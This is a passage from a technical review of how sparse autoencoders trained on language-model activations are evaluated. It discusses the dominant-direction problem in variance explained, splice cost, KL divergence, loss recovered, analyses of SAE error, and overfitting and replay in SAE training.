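Many published SAEs avoid most of the problem through preprocessing. Delisle and Tan compared content and total FVU for several collections. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope (Google's SAEs for Gemma 2), Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, but 1.49 for Pythia and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3. Individual layers can differ from the median. For Gemma Scope's SAEs on layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the ratio is about 1.56.

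OpenAI's SAEs have a low ratio because they rescale every activation to the same length, so massive activations no longer stand out. One GPT-2 SAE has a ratio of 1.03 when measured on these rescaled activations, but 10.9 in the model's original units. The choice of units therefore determines how much PC1 counts, as well as how tokens are weighted, which the previous section discussed.

Qwen Scope, a collection for the Qwen models, instead filters activations with extreme lengths out of the training data, but its developers did not specify the cutoff. On unfiltered text, the median ratio of content to total FVU is 98.8. Delisle and Tan then removed activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. In the early and middle layers they tested, every cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. In a late layer, the cutoff of 20 times the median removed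 nothing and the ratio stayed near 4, so papers that filter activations need to state their cutoff.

Filtering can also lower variance explained even though it removes the tokens that an SAE handles worst. For one Qwen Scope SAE at layer 18, variance explained is 77.5% on all tokens and 67.1% after filtering. The unfiltered score is higher because the SAE captures much of the huge variance along PC1. But without filtering, its errors outside PC1 total more than 20 times the content variance, compared with about a third of it after filtering.

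### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy called bypass. They compute PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. Before giving a reconstruction to the model, they add the original PC1 component back. The model depends on that component, since replacing it with its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B raised next-token loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats.

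On held-out text, bypass lowered content FVU by 33.9% for Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other eight models, probably because it frees latents for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. These tokens can't fully explain the improvement, since ordinary tokens accounted for 84% of it in GPT-2.

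Bypass also has a small advantage in the comparison because it uses 65 numbers, the PC1 component plus 64 active latents. Delisle and Tan repeated the test on four models with 63 latents plus PC1. Bypass kept 99% of its gain on Qwen and between 68% and 80% on the other three. It also made the latents with the largest effects on the model more reproducible between training runs.

Even with bypass, the Qwen SAEs leave 22% of the content variance unexplained. Bypass also copies the PC1 component directly from the activation, so the SAE does not explain what that component means. In some models with a dominant direction, bypass barely reduces the content error. In DINOv2, a vision model, PC1 holds 96% of the variance in image-patch activations. Its SAEs had a total FVU of 1.3% and a content FVU of 34.3%, which bypass reduced only to 33.3%.

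Changing the vision model had a much larger effect on total FVU. Some versions of DINOv2 have registers, which are extra tokens where the model can store intermediate results instead of using background patches. With registers, PC1's share of the variance fell to 4%, and the SAEs' total FVU rose to 43%, close to their content FVU of 44%. Most of the drop in variance explained, from 99% to 57%, came from losing a direction that was easy to reconstruct.

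Researchers can report content FVU for an existing SAE without retraining it, by finding PC1 and then summing the squared errors and distances outside it. In layer 3 of Pythia-160M, no single direction dominates the variance left after removing PC1, since the second principal component holds only about 11% of it. If one did, removing PC1 alone would be of little use.

### Splice cost

Content FVU still gives errors of the same size equal weight in every direction outside PC1. But two such errors can have very different effects on the model's predictions if its later layers respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to the other.

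To measure those effects, researchers splice the SAE into the model. They run the model on some text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and let the later layers compute predictions from those. The model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

splice cost = loss with reconstructions − loss with original activations

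For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 3.96 nats and an increase of 0.081 nats from splicing in the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Since e^−0.081 is about 0.92, this increase means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls by about 8%.

The next table lists splice cost and variance explained for six of their models, and shows what bypass changed. Each splice cost comes from a single SAE and about 18,000 predictions.

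| Model | Variance explained | Splice cost in nats | Fall in content FVU with bypass | Fall in splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 0.115 | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 99.56% | 0.081 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.17% | 0.089 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.14% | 0.108 | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.72% | 0.238 | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.33% | 0.080 | 0.8% | 2.8% |

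The Qwen SAE explains far more variance than the Gemma-2-9B one but does more damage when spliced in. From Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, variance explained falls by less than half a percentage point, while the damage from splicing in the SAE more than doubles. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* describes a similar pattern in middle layers, where, at a fixed sparsity, the larger activation variance of larger models inflated R² while the SAEs preserved the models' behaviour less well. The post is a personal research log and does not claim to establish a scaling law.

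Splice cost can respond to problems with PC1, but content FVU does not reliably predict splice cost. On Pythia-1.4B, bypass cut splice cost by a tenth while barely changing content FVU. Whitening lowered content FVU and raised total FVU on both Qwen and GPT-2, but the loss with reconstructions fell by 0.040 nats on Qwen and rose by 0.022 nats on GPT-2. Neither FVU measure correctly predicted the direction of the loss change on both models.

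Within one SAE design, reconstruction error can closely track the increase in the language model's loss when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. When Gao and colleagues varied only the dictionary width, with L0 fixed, squared error had a clean power-law relationship with this loss increase. The relationship differed between designs, and at the same squared error, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions. This relationship also failed to hold in some cases when the researchers changed k after training. Researchers can therefore use reconstruction error in place of the loss increase while tuning one design, but they need both measures to compare designs.

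### KL divergence

Splice cost looks only at the probability of the correct token. KL divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution before and after splicing:

KL = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

P is the distribution with the original activations, Q is the one with the reconstructions, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Researchers average it over positions in the text.

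Suppose a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05. After splicing, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.05. The correct token's probability has not changed, so the splice cost is zero. But the most likely token has changed, and the KL divergence is 0.5 × log(10) + 0.05 × log(0.1), or about 1.04 nats.

The average increase in loss from splicing in reconstructions can also hide damage, because a reconstruction sometimes raises the probability of the correct token by luck, and these gains offset drops in probability elsewhere. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so its average has no such cancellation.

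Researchers disagree about whether an SAE should preserve the whole output distribution. In the discussion under Wes Gurnee's 2024 post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, one commenter argued that small changes in the probabilities of wrong tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain, and that a fall in the probability of the correct token is better evidence that the SAE has lost something of interest. The commenter accepted that this test would miss cases where the model is confidently wrong and the SAE changes how it is wrong. Reporting both the change in the whole distribution and the change in the correct token's probability lets readers see whether the damage mainly affects correct predictions.

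### Loss recovered

A splice cost of 0.2 nats is hard to judge on its own. Many papers therefore convert it to a percentage by comparing it with the damage from destroying the layer's output altogether:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

The ablated loss is usually the loss with all the activations set to zero. Brzozowski and Chung still used this definition in 2026.

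Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats when intact, 3.2 with the SAE and 10 with zeros in place of the SAE's output. The loss recovered is (10 − 3.2) / (10 − 3.0) = 6.8 / 7, or 97%. An SAE that raised the loss to 4.0 would still recover 86%, although the typical probability of the correct token would fall to 37% of its original value. Both percentages are high because zeros raise the loss so much that the denominator is large, so a weak SAE can score well just by doing much less damage than zeros.

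The choice of baseline can change the percentage greatly. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the mean activation instead of zeros, so an SAE scores 0 if its reconstructions help the model no more than a constant vector would. If that baseline gave a loss of 5 nats in our example, the same SAE would recover 90% instead of 97%. Splicing in the SAE raises the loss by 0.2 nats in both cases, so readers can work out either percentage from the baseline's loss if a paper reports the intact and spliced losses.

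Gao and colleagues suggest instead interpreting the spliced loss by how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach it. When they spliced their SAE of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation measure.

The two figures differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Going from 3.0 to 3.2 nats is then equivalent to dividing compute by (3.2 / 3.0)^20, which is about 3.6. The SAE that recovers 97% of the loss would leave a model equivalent to one trained with 28% of the original compute. This measure requires knowing how loss falls with compute for comparable models, which outside researchers often don't know for a commercial system. It also doesn't show whether the spliced model makes the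 same mistakes as a smaller model would.

### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

An SAE's error can do more damage than a random error of the same length, which suggests that the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Gurnee tested this in March 2024 on SAEs for GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens. He compared the effect of replacing each activation with its SAE reconstruction to the effect of replacing it with a random point at the same distance. In the residual stream, the running total of all earlier layers' outputs, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random points. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

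Several simple explanations for the gap failed. Correcting the length of the reconstructions did not remove it, so shrinkage was not the cause. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation of a single token, which ruled out a build-up of related errors across a passage. The high average was not due to a few extreme cases, because the whole distribution of KL values had shifted upwards. But the gap varied widely from token to token, and many reconstructions increased KL no more than a random point did.

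Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that lowering reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful. Commenters on his post doubted that the comparison with random errors was fair. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any direction that the later layers use, so most of a random error has little effect on the model's output. An SAE's error might consist of real features that it missed or measured badly, and errors in those would affect the output. On this view, the gap could be mild evidence that SAEs find directions that the model uses.

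Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with a more realistic kind of random error. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the error's direction. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other text. Both kinds of error changed the model's predictions much more than uniformly random errors of the same length. At layer 6, their effect was nearly the same as that of the SAE's errors, but the match varied considerably between layers.

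This reply removes most of the case for calling the errors pathological, but SAE errors still do roughly as much damage as other errors that follow the natural variation of the activations. The length of an error also still fails to predict its effect unless we know its direction. A related experiment in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also suggests that reconstructions are fairly realistic. The experiment moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's output changed fastest. This happened at about step 41 when the target was a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, and at about step 52 when the target was random.

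Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs generally have a large squared error but a low KL divergence. One worry is that the later layers may use the reconstructions to reach the right prediction through a different computation. Measuring only how much the output changes when the reconstructions are spliced in would not detect this, so a researcher who wants to describe the original computation still needs a reconstruction score.

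### What is left in the error

Whether a larger SAE would remove the damage depends on what the errors contain. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error vector from the original activation, then tested it on held-out activations. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. They call the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

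Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers they examined, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size as SAEs became wider at a fixed L0, while the linear error shrank. They infer that the linear error contains features a wider SAE could still learn, and that the nonlinear error contains fewer of them. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error had a higher FVU, 59% against 54%, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences support the distinction but are fairly small. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly as the SAEs became wider.

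A better encoder did not remove the nonlinear error either. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder and searched for better coefficients for every activation at the same L0. This reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

They also spliced in the SAE's reconstruction with either the linear or the nonlinear error added back, and measured how much of the increase in loss from splicing disappeared. Each part accounted for a share of the increase roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part was perhaps slightly more harmful than expected. So this split does not isolate a small, especially damaging component that could explain Gurnee's result. It does suggest that widening an SAE will not remove all of the increase in loss.

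*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report of preliminary work on Gemma-2-2B, studies how the model chooses a verb that agrees with "girls" after a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers kept only the latents and error terms that seemed important for this choice and replaced the rest with their averages. Removing the residual stream error terms as well did far more harm than removing those from the attention and feed-forward layers.

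Transferring error terms from a phrase with the other verb form also pushed the model towards that form, so the errors seem to carry some information about the sentence. This counts against one commenter's suggestion that they may only keep the activations within the range that later layers can handle. The researchers proposed that the errors hold intermediate steps of features that the model builds over several layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that structure spread across layers does not by itself force an SAE at one layer to make errors. It lists dense structure and imperfect training as other possible sources, and the experiments so far do not show how much each contributes.

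### Which scores to report together

Reporting both total and content FVU addresses the problem of a dominant direction, especially if the paper also gives PC1's share of the variance. Content FVU shows how well the SAE reconstructs everything outside PC1. It can't replace total FVU, because an SAE that lost only the PC1 component would have a perfect content FVU but ruin Qwen's predictions.

Splice cost and KL divergence together measure how reconstruction errors affect the model. Reports should give both in nats, beside the intact model's loss, because a score scaled against a high-loss baseline can hide the damage. Both also need to cover the same tokens as the reconstruction scores. When Delisle and Tan removed massive activations from the training data for GPT-2, the resulting SAEs had a content FVU of 13.4% on ordinary tokens, slightly better than the standard SAEs' 13.6%. But when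 these SAEs were spliced in at every token, the loss was 5.32 nats instead of 4.11.

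## Why can a score on the training activations be too high, and by how much?

Each of the scores described so far is usually better on an SAE's training activations than on held-out ones. The size of this generalisation gap depends mainly on the number of training activations per latent.

### How fitting lowers the training error

A score on the training activations is too high even when we fit only a single constant. Suppose activations scatter around a true mean with an average squared distance of σ², and we estimate that mean by averaging N of them. This estimate minimises the average squared distance to those N activations, so the distance is smaller than it would be from the true mean, at (1 − 1/N)σ² on average. For a new activation, the average is (1 + 1/N)σ², because the error in our estimate adds to the activation's own scatter. With N = 10, the error is 0.9σ² on the training activations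 and 1.1σ² on new ones.

A latent's decoder direction behaves in much the same way. Suppose a latent is active with a coefficient of 1 on m training activations, and subtracting the other latents' contributions from each activation leaves the true direction plus noise with an average squared length of σ². The direction with the lowest squared error is the average of these m remainders. Compared with the true direction, this average lowers the total error on the m training activations by σ² and raises it on m new ones by σ². The resulting gap of 2σ² doesn't depend on m, because a rarer latent has a less accurate direction but the SAE also uses it less often.

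Over n latents, the difference adds up to 2nσ². Dividing by the N training activations gives

generalisation gap ≈ (2n / N) × σ²

The fraction 2n/N also equals the number of encoder and decoder weights, 2n × d, divided by the number of entries in the stored activations, N × d. It is 0.12% for the GPT-2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, with 3,072 latents and 5 million activations, and 0.57% for their Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, with 14,336 latents. For the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 131,072 latents and 8 billion activations, it is 0.003%.

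These figures are rough and probably too low. The calculation assumes that the codes are correct, that latents do not overlap, and that the noise in one activation is unrelated to the noise in the next. Training also fits the encoder, which widens the gap. Tokens from the same passage are correlated, so 5 million of them carry less information than 5 million independent draws.

### One latent per stored activation

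When m = 1, the latent's direction is a copy of one activation, including its noise. The SAE from the first section, with k = 1 and one such latent for every stored activation, is the extreme case of memorisation. It explains 100% of the variance on its training set.

For a new activation, the SAE uses the stored direction that makes the smallest angle with it. If c is the cosine of that angle, the SAE explains a share c² of the activation's squared length. How large c² gets depends on how much structure the activations have. Suppose they have none, so that every entry is an independent Gaussian number with a mean of zero and the same variance. The cosine between two such activations then varies around zero with a variance of about 1/d, and the largest of N cosines is about √(2 ln N / d). This gives

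share explained ≈ 2 ln N / d

With 5 million stored activations of 768 entries, the result is 2 × 15.4 / 768, or about 4%. This approximation is slightly too high, and the true average is nearer 3.5%. Doubling the number of stored activations adds less than 0.2 percentage points. Explaining half the variance in this way would take more than 10^100 stored activations.

In the Gaussian case, nothing about one activation helps to reconstruct another. Real activations are much more regular, so a stored direction would fit a new activation better. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein, 2010) uses the same construction to warn that performance on new examples "is likely to disappoint".

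In practice, SAEs have far fewer latents than training activations. The GPT-2 SAEs in Delisle and Tan's experiments had about 1,600 stored activations for each latent. Since 64 latents were active on each activation, the average latent fired on about 104,000 activations. An SAE like this cannot give every activation its own latent, though it could still do so for a few.

### Memorising, fitting noise and missing rare features

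An SAE can do worse on new activations for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Memorising a single activation takes up a whole latent. Training lowers the total squared error, and a latent that stores one activation can reduce that total by at most that activation's error, while a latent for a recurring feature reduces it each time the feature occurs. When latents are scarce, memorising an activation is therefore a good use of a latent only if the activation has an unusually large error or appears many times in the training set.

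Some training methods start latents in a memorised state. Bricken and colleagues periodically pointed each latent that had stopped firing along a single activation. They sampled these activations with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on each, which favoured badly reconstructed ones. If training continues on new data, such a latent lowers the loss only if its direction also suits other activations. Under replay, the original activation comes back, and the latent can lower the loss by fitting it again.

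The 2n/N estimate describes the effect of fitting noise. A latent that fits noise still represents a recurring feature, but its direction tilts towards chance patterns in the training sample. The resulting error is spread over all the latents and shrinks steadily with more data.

A rare feature may also be missing from the training set. Bricken and colleagues report that their latents typically fire on between one activation in a thousand and one in a million, and that they kept finding rarer ones as they made the dictionary larger. A feature that occurs once in a million activations appears about 8,000 times in their training data, but only about five times in a stored set of 5 million activations. If it occurs once in 10 million, there is a 61% chance that the smaller set does not contain it, and more passes over the same set cannot fix that.

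An SAE can have no generalisation gap and still lack latents for thousands of rare features. If a feature appears in the training set but too rarely for the SAE to learn a latent for it, the SAE makes the same error on that feature in training and held-out activations, so the two scores match.

### When toy models store data points

Experiments on very small networks show how a shortage of data can change what a network represents. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, used artificial vectors with 10,000 entries, one for each feature. Each entry was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and the researchers scaled every vector to length 1. Their network compressed a vector x to just two numbers, h, and reconstructed all 10,000 entries from them:

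h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They varied the number of training vectors, T, and trained each network for 50,000 steps, using all T vectors at every step.

When there were few training vectors, the network placed them at the corners of a regular polygon in the two-dimensional space of h, and the directions for individual features looked scattered. With about 5,000 or more training vectors, the directions for five features formed a pentagon instead, and the network barely represented the other 9,995 features.

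Between these two regimes, the network showed neither arrangement cleanly, and the test loss rose to a peak before it fell. Over part of the range, adding data made the network worse on new vectors, a pattern known as double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four random training sets at each size to check that the peak was not a fluke. They also found the peak in networks with more than two hidden dimensions, although it depended on the training settings.

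In one of the outside replications published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found the same regimes, but his networks began to learn general features only at about 20,000 vectors. When he varied how rare the features were, the switch to general features came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. Changing the strength of weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not change this threshold. The threshold was less consistent for networks with more hidden dimensions.

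Jermyn also repeated individual vectors. Two or three copies made no difference, but in a set of 30,000 vectors, a vector that appeared five times displaced one of the five features. When he repeated more than five different vectors, the network stored five of them and none of the features. A network can therefore store a few data points even when it has enough data to learn general features.

These networks differ from SAEs, which limits the comparison. They compress vectors of 10,000 entries into two numbers and have no sparsity penalty, while an SAE expands an activation into thousands of latents and uses a few at a time. They also trained on every vector 50,000 times. Henighan and colleagues expect their account of memorisation to be too simple for real models.

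An SAE trained on 1,600 activations per latent has far more data for its size than the toy models had when they stored individual vectors. The number of times each feature appears is probably a more useful guide. In a stored set of 5 million activations, a feature that occurs in one of every thousand appears 5,000 times, while one that occurs in one of every million appears five times. The same SAE could therefore have plenty of data for common features and too little for rare ones, though the threshold of ten appearances comes from the toy models and may not hold for SAEs.

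### What the mathematical bounds guarantee

Mathematicians have worked out limits on how large the gap can be. Vainsencher and colleagues consider activations of length 1 and dictionaries of n unit-length directions. They measure the error on an activation by the length of x − x̂, without squaring it, using the best possible coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most λ. If the N training activations are independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), every such dictionary satisfies

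expected error ≤ sample error + √(dn ln(4λ√N) / 2N) + √(t / 2N) + √(4 / N)

The bound holds for every dictionary, so it covers whichever one training produces. This makes the result useful, since no known algorithm always finds the best dictionary for a sample.

The first square root is the largest term in practice. For the GPT-2 SAEs, d is 768, n is 3,072 and N is 5 million. Even with λ = 1, about the smallest value that allows a good reconstruction, the term is about 1.5. Setting every coefficient to zero already keeps the error for an activation of length 1 to no more than 1, so the bound is uninformative here. With the 8 billion activations of Bricken and colleagues and a dictionary of 4,096 latents, the term falls to about 0.04, which is small enough to make the bound informative. For their largest dictionary, it is about 0.23.

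Even then, the theorem does not quite describe an SAE. It assumes the best coefficients for each activation, whereas an SAE's encoder predicts them and may predict worse on new activations. It also assumes independent draws, and tokens from the same passage are not independent.

A second theorem in the paper covers codes with at most k non-zero coefficients, as in a TopK SAE, but only for dictionaries whose directions are nearly at right angles to each other. For any latent and any k − 1 others, the absolute dot products between its direction and theirs must add up to less than 1. With k = 64, a latent's absolute dot products with the 63 latents most similar to it must therefore average less than 0.016. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute dot product of about 0.03, so even a random dictionary would fail the condition.

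Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, extend this kind of result to many other sparsity penalties, types of dictionary and data distributions. Their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to √(ln N / N), so halving the bound takes slightly more than four times as many activations. They also show that the expected loss of the dictionary with the lowest loss on the sample exceeds that of the best possible dictionary by at most twice the bound. The loss here includes both the squared error and the sparsity penalty.

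Both papers give worst-case limits, which can be far above the actual gap, so a bound of 1.5 is no evidence that an SAE has memorised anything. Vainsencher and colleagues also prove a version that shrinks roughly as 1/N if the sample error on the right-hand side is first multiplied by a constant slightly above 1. Its constants are too large for practical use (one is 480²), but it shows that part of the gap is proportional to the error itself, as in the 2n/N estimate.

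### How large is the gap in practice?

Overfitting was a concern from the start of SAE research. Bricken and colleagues describe it as a significant problem with the standard dictionary-learning methods they tried before SAEs. For their SAEs, they collected 10 billion activations from 40 million passages and used just over 8 billion of them without repeating any, which they say was important for the best results. Some of the first SAE experiments on a language model, in 2022, used about 15 million stored vectors for dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents. The losses from these experiments were training losses, and the researchers suspected that too little data had caused some of their problems.

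Two tables in the appendix to Delisle and Tan's paper allow a rough estimate of the gap. Each training run drew 20,000 batches of 4,096 activations from a stored set of 5 million, which is about 82 million draws, or 16 passes over the set. One table gives content FVU on 100,000 of the training activations, and the other on 200,000 tokens of test text. The last two columns below give our calculation of how much higher the error is on the test text, as a percentage of the training error, for the standard SAEs and for those trained with bypass, which removes PC1 first.

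| Model | Latents | Training content FVU | Test content FVU | Difference, standard | Difference, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 11.59% | 11.25% | −3.0% | −2.8% |
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 14.14% | 14.06% | −0.6% | −0.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 15.14% | 14.87% | −1.8% | −1.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 22.90% | 22.65% | −1.1% | −1.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 20.69% | 20.83% | +0.7% | +0.9% |
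| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 31.58% | 32.98% | +4.4% | +3.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 21.03% | 21.70% | +3.2% | +3.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 28.16% | 28.36% | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 24.67% | 25.51% | +3.4% | +3.9% |

For four of the nine models, the SAEs score better on held-out text than on their training text. Fitting the training text can't cause that, so the held-out text was probably a little easier for those models. The comparison therefore mixes the generalisation gap with differences between the texts, which could hide part of the gap or exaggerate it.

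The training figures also come from a single SAE per model, while the test figures average three or five SAEs. This matters most for the standard Qwen SAEs. In a separate test, their content FVU varied by about ±0.8 percentage points between training runs, more than half of the 1.4-point difference in the table. The bypass SAEs for Qwen varied by less than ±0.1 points, much less than their 0.6-point difference, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

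The differences follow the pattern that fitting would produce. All the SAEs were trained on the same number of activations, and those with more than 9,000 latents all do worse on the test text, while the narrower ones all do better. But the wider SAEs in these experiments also belong to larger models, and which texts are easy may depend on the model. The widest SAEs also don't have the largest differences, and several differences are well above the 2n/N estimate, which is at most 0.7% here.

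In total variance explained, a gap of a few percent of the error would be less than 0.002 percentage points for Qwen, because PC1 holds nearly all the variance, and about 0.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. Changing the length of evaluation passages moved the variance explained by one Pythia-160M SAE by more than nine points. For SAEs like these, a mismatch in formulas or text could easily outweigh the advantage of scoring on the training set.

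Researchers could remove the effect of one text being harder than the other by training two SAEs, one on text A and one on text B, and scoring both on both texts. Suppose the SAE trained on A has an error of 0.200 on A and 0.215 on B, and the SAE trained on B has an error of 0.205 on A and 0.210 on B. The average error is 0.205 on the text each SAE was trained on and 0.210 on the other text, so the gap is 0.005. Text B is harder for both SAEs, but each average includes it once, so its extra difficulty cancels out of the gap.

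Small datasets leave more room for memorisation. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a vision model's activations for photographs of aircraft. The training set contained about 8,000 images with 49 activations each, or about 392,000 activations in total. The SAE had 8,192 latents, more than one for every training image, and Sharma trained it for 100 passes through the data.

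This SAE still explained 99.78% of the variance on test images. Sharma reports no matching score for the training images, so we can't calculate the gap between the two. But the training score can't exceed 100%, so it is at most 0.22 percentage points higher than the test score. The training error could still be a small fraction of the test error. The high test score also doesn't rule out that the SAE nearly copies its input, since copying works equally well on new images.

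A training score would be hard to interpret in this case because Sharma had also fine-tuned the vision model on the same training images. The model's activations may differ systematically on images it was trained on, and that alone could make an SAE's error differ between training and held-out images. To measure the gap caused by the SAE's own training, both sets of activations would have to come from images not used to train the vision model.

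## What happens when an autoencoder is trained many times on the same stored activations?

Repeated training on the same activations lowers an SAE's held-out score a lot if the stored set is small, but barely if it is large enough. The size needed depends mainly on the dictionary width. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from 96 training runs that differ only in width, length of training and amount of repetition.

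### Unique activations and presentations

In replay, an SAE trains on the same stored activations more than once. U is the number of different activations in the stored set, or buffer, and P is the number of presentations, which counts every activation the optimiser receives, including repeats. P equals U when a training run uses every activation once, and exceeds U with replay. The SAE makes P / U passes over the buffer, so with 20 million stored activations and 1.28 billion presentations, it makes 64 passes.

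More presentations give the optimiser more chances to fit the features that occur in the buffer but, as the previous section noted, they can't supply a missing one. If a feature appears in a fraction p of activations, and the stored activations are independent draws, then

probability that the buffer lacks the feature = (1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU)

If a feature occurs once in 10 million activations, the chance that it never appears in the stored data is about 90% with one million activations and 14% with 20 million. A buffer of 20 million contains two examples of the feature on average. Over 64 passes, the SAE trains on those two examples 128 times in total, but the repetition adds no evidence about which parts of them belong to the feature and which are noise.

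The formula assumes independent draws, so it somewhat understates how easily a real buffer can miss a feature. A feature for a rare topic tends to occur many times in one document and nowhere in thousands of others. Koriagin and colleagues use the formula as a reason to run their experiment, not as a guarantee.

### How much replay researchers use

The number of training passes over stored activations varies widely between studies. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) stored between 5 and 50 million activations and usually made one to three passes, though larger dictionaries took longer to converge. They trained the dictionaries in their main interpretability comparison for ten passes. Sharma made 100 passes over the aircraft activations described in the previous section.

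*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes SAEs trained on 500 million stored activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took most of their checkpoints at the second pass, based on the variance explained on validation data. That score may have levelled off afterwards rather than fallen, so their choice doesn't show that further passes did harm.

Bricken and colleagues used each activation only once. They say the number of latents that stop firing during training depends partly on whether activations are reused, as well as on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of tokens taken from each passage. But they did not publish a controlled comparison of fresh and repeated activations. None of these studies shows how much reuse matters when everything else stays the same.

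### The 96 runs

Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The SAEs had an average of 32 active latents and widths of 16k, 32k, 64k and 128k. They trained each width for 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion presentations of activations. For each combination of width and training length, they tried eight buffer sizes, from a buffer as large as the number of presentations (one pass) down to 1/128 of that (128 passes).

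The eight SAEs in each group are trained on the same number of presentations, so they receive the same number of optimiser updates. A difference in their scores therefore comes from the data rather than the amount of training. The researchers scored every SAE on the same million held-out tokens, none of which appeared in any buffer. They scaled each activation to length 1 before giving it to the SAE, so the scores are not directly comparable with scores in the model's original units.

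The smallest buffers gave clearly worse results. This table compares the two ends of the range for 128 million presentations:

| Latents | Variance explained, 128 passes over 1M | Variance explained, one pass over 128M | Extra unexplained variance with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 58.0% | 63.9% | 16% |
| 32k | 58.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
| 64k | 58.6% | 66.5% | 24% |

The last column shows our calculation of how much larger the unexplained variance is with the small buffer. With fresh activations, the SAE with 64k latents explains 2.6 percentage points more of the variance than the one with 16k. With a buffer of a million activations, that advantage shrinks to 0.6 points, and the 64k SAE does no better than the 32k one. The extra latents help little when the buffer has so few examples to train them on.

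### Where the score levels off

As the buffer grows, the held-out score rises quickly and then levels off. Koriagin and colleagues consider an SAE to have reached this plateau if its variance explained is within 0.5 percentage points of the best score for the same width and number of presentations. The next table gives the smallest buffer that met this test, the number of passes over it, and the best score in each group.

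| Latents | 128M presentations | 640M presentations | 1.28B presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8M, 16 passes (63.9%) | 20M, 32 passes (65.2%) | 20M, 64 passes (65.3%) |
| 32k | 16M, 8 passes (66.1%) | 40M, 16 passes (68.0%) | 40M, 32 passes (68.1%) |
| 64k | 16M, 8 passes (66.5%) | 80M, 8 passes (70.0%) | 80M, 16 passes (70.3%) |
| 128k | 16M, 8 passes (67.3%) | 80M, 8 passes (71.1%) | 160M, 8 passes (72.0%) |

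Each buffer in a group is twice the size of the one before, so the table shows only roughly where the plateau starts. For 16k latents and 1.28 billion presentations, a buffer of 10 million failed the test and one of 20 million passed it, so the threshold lies somewhere between the two.

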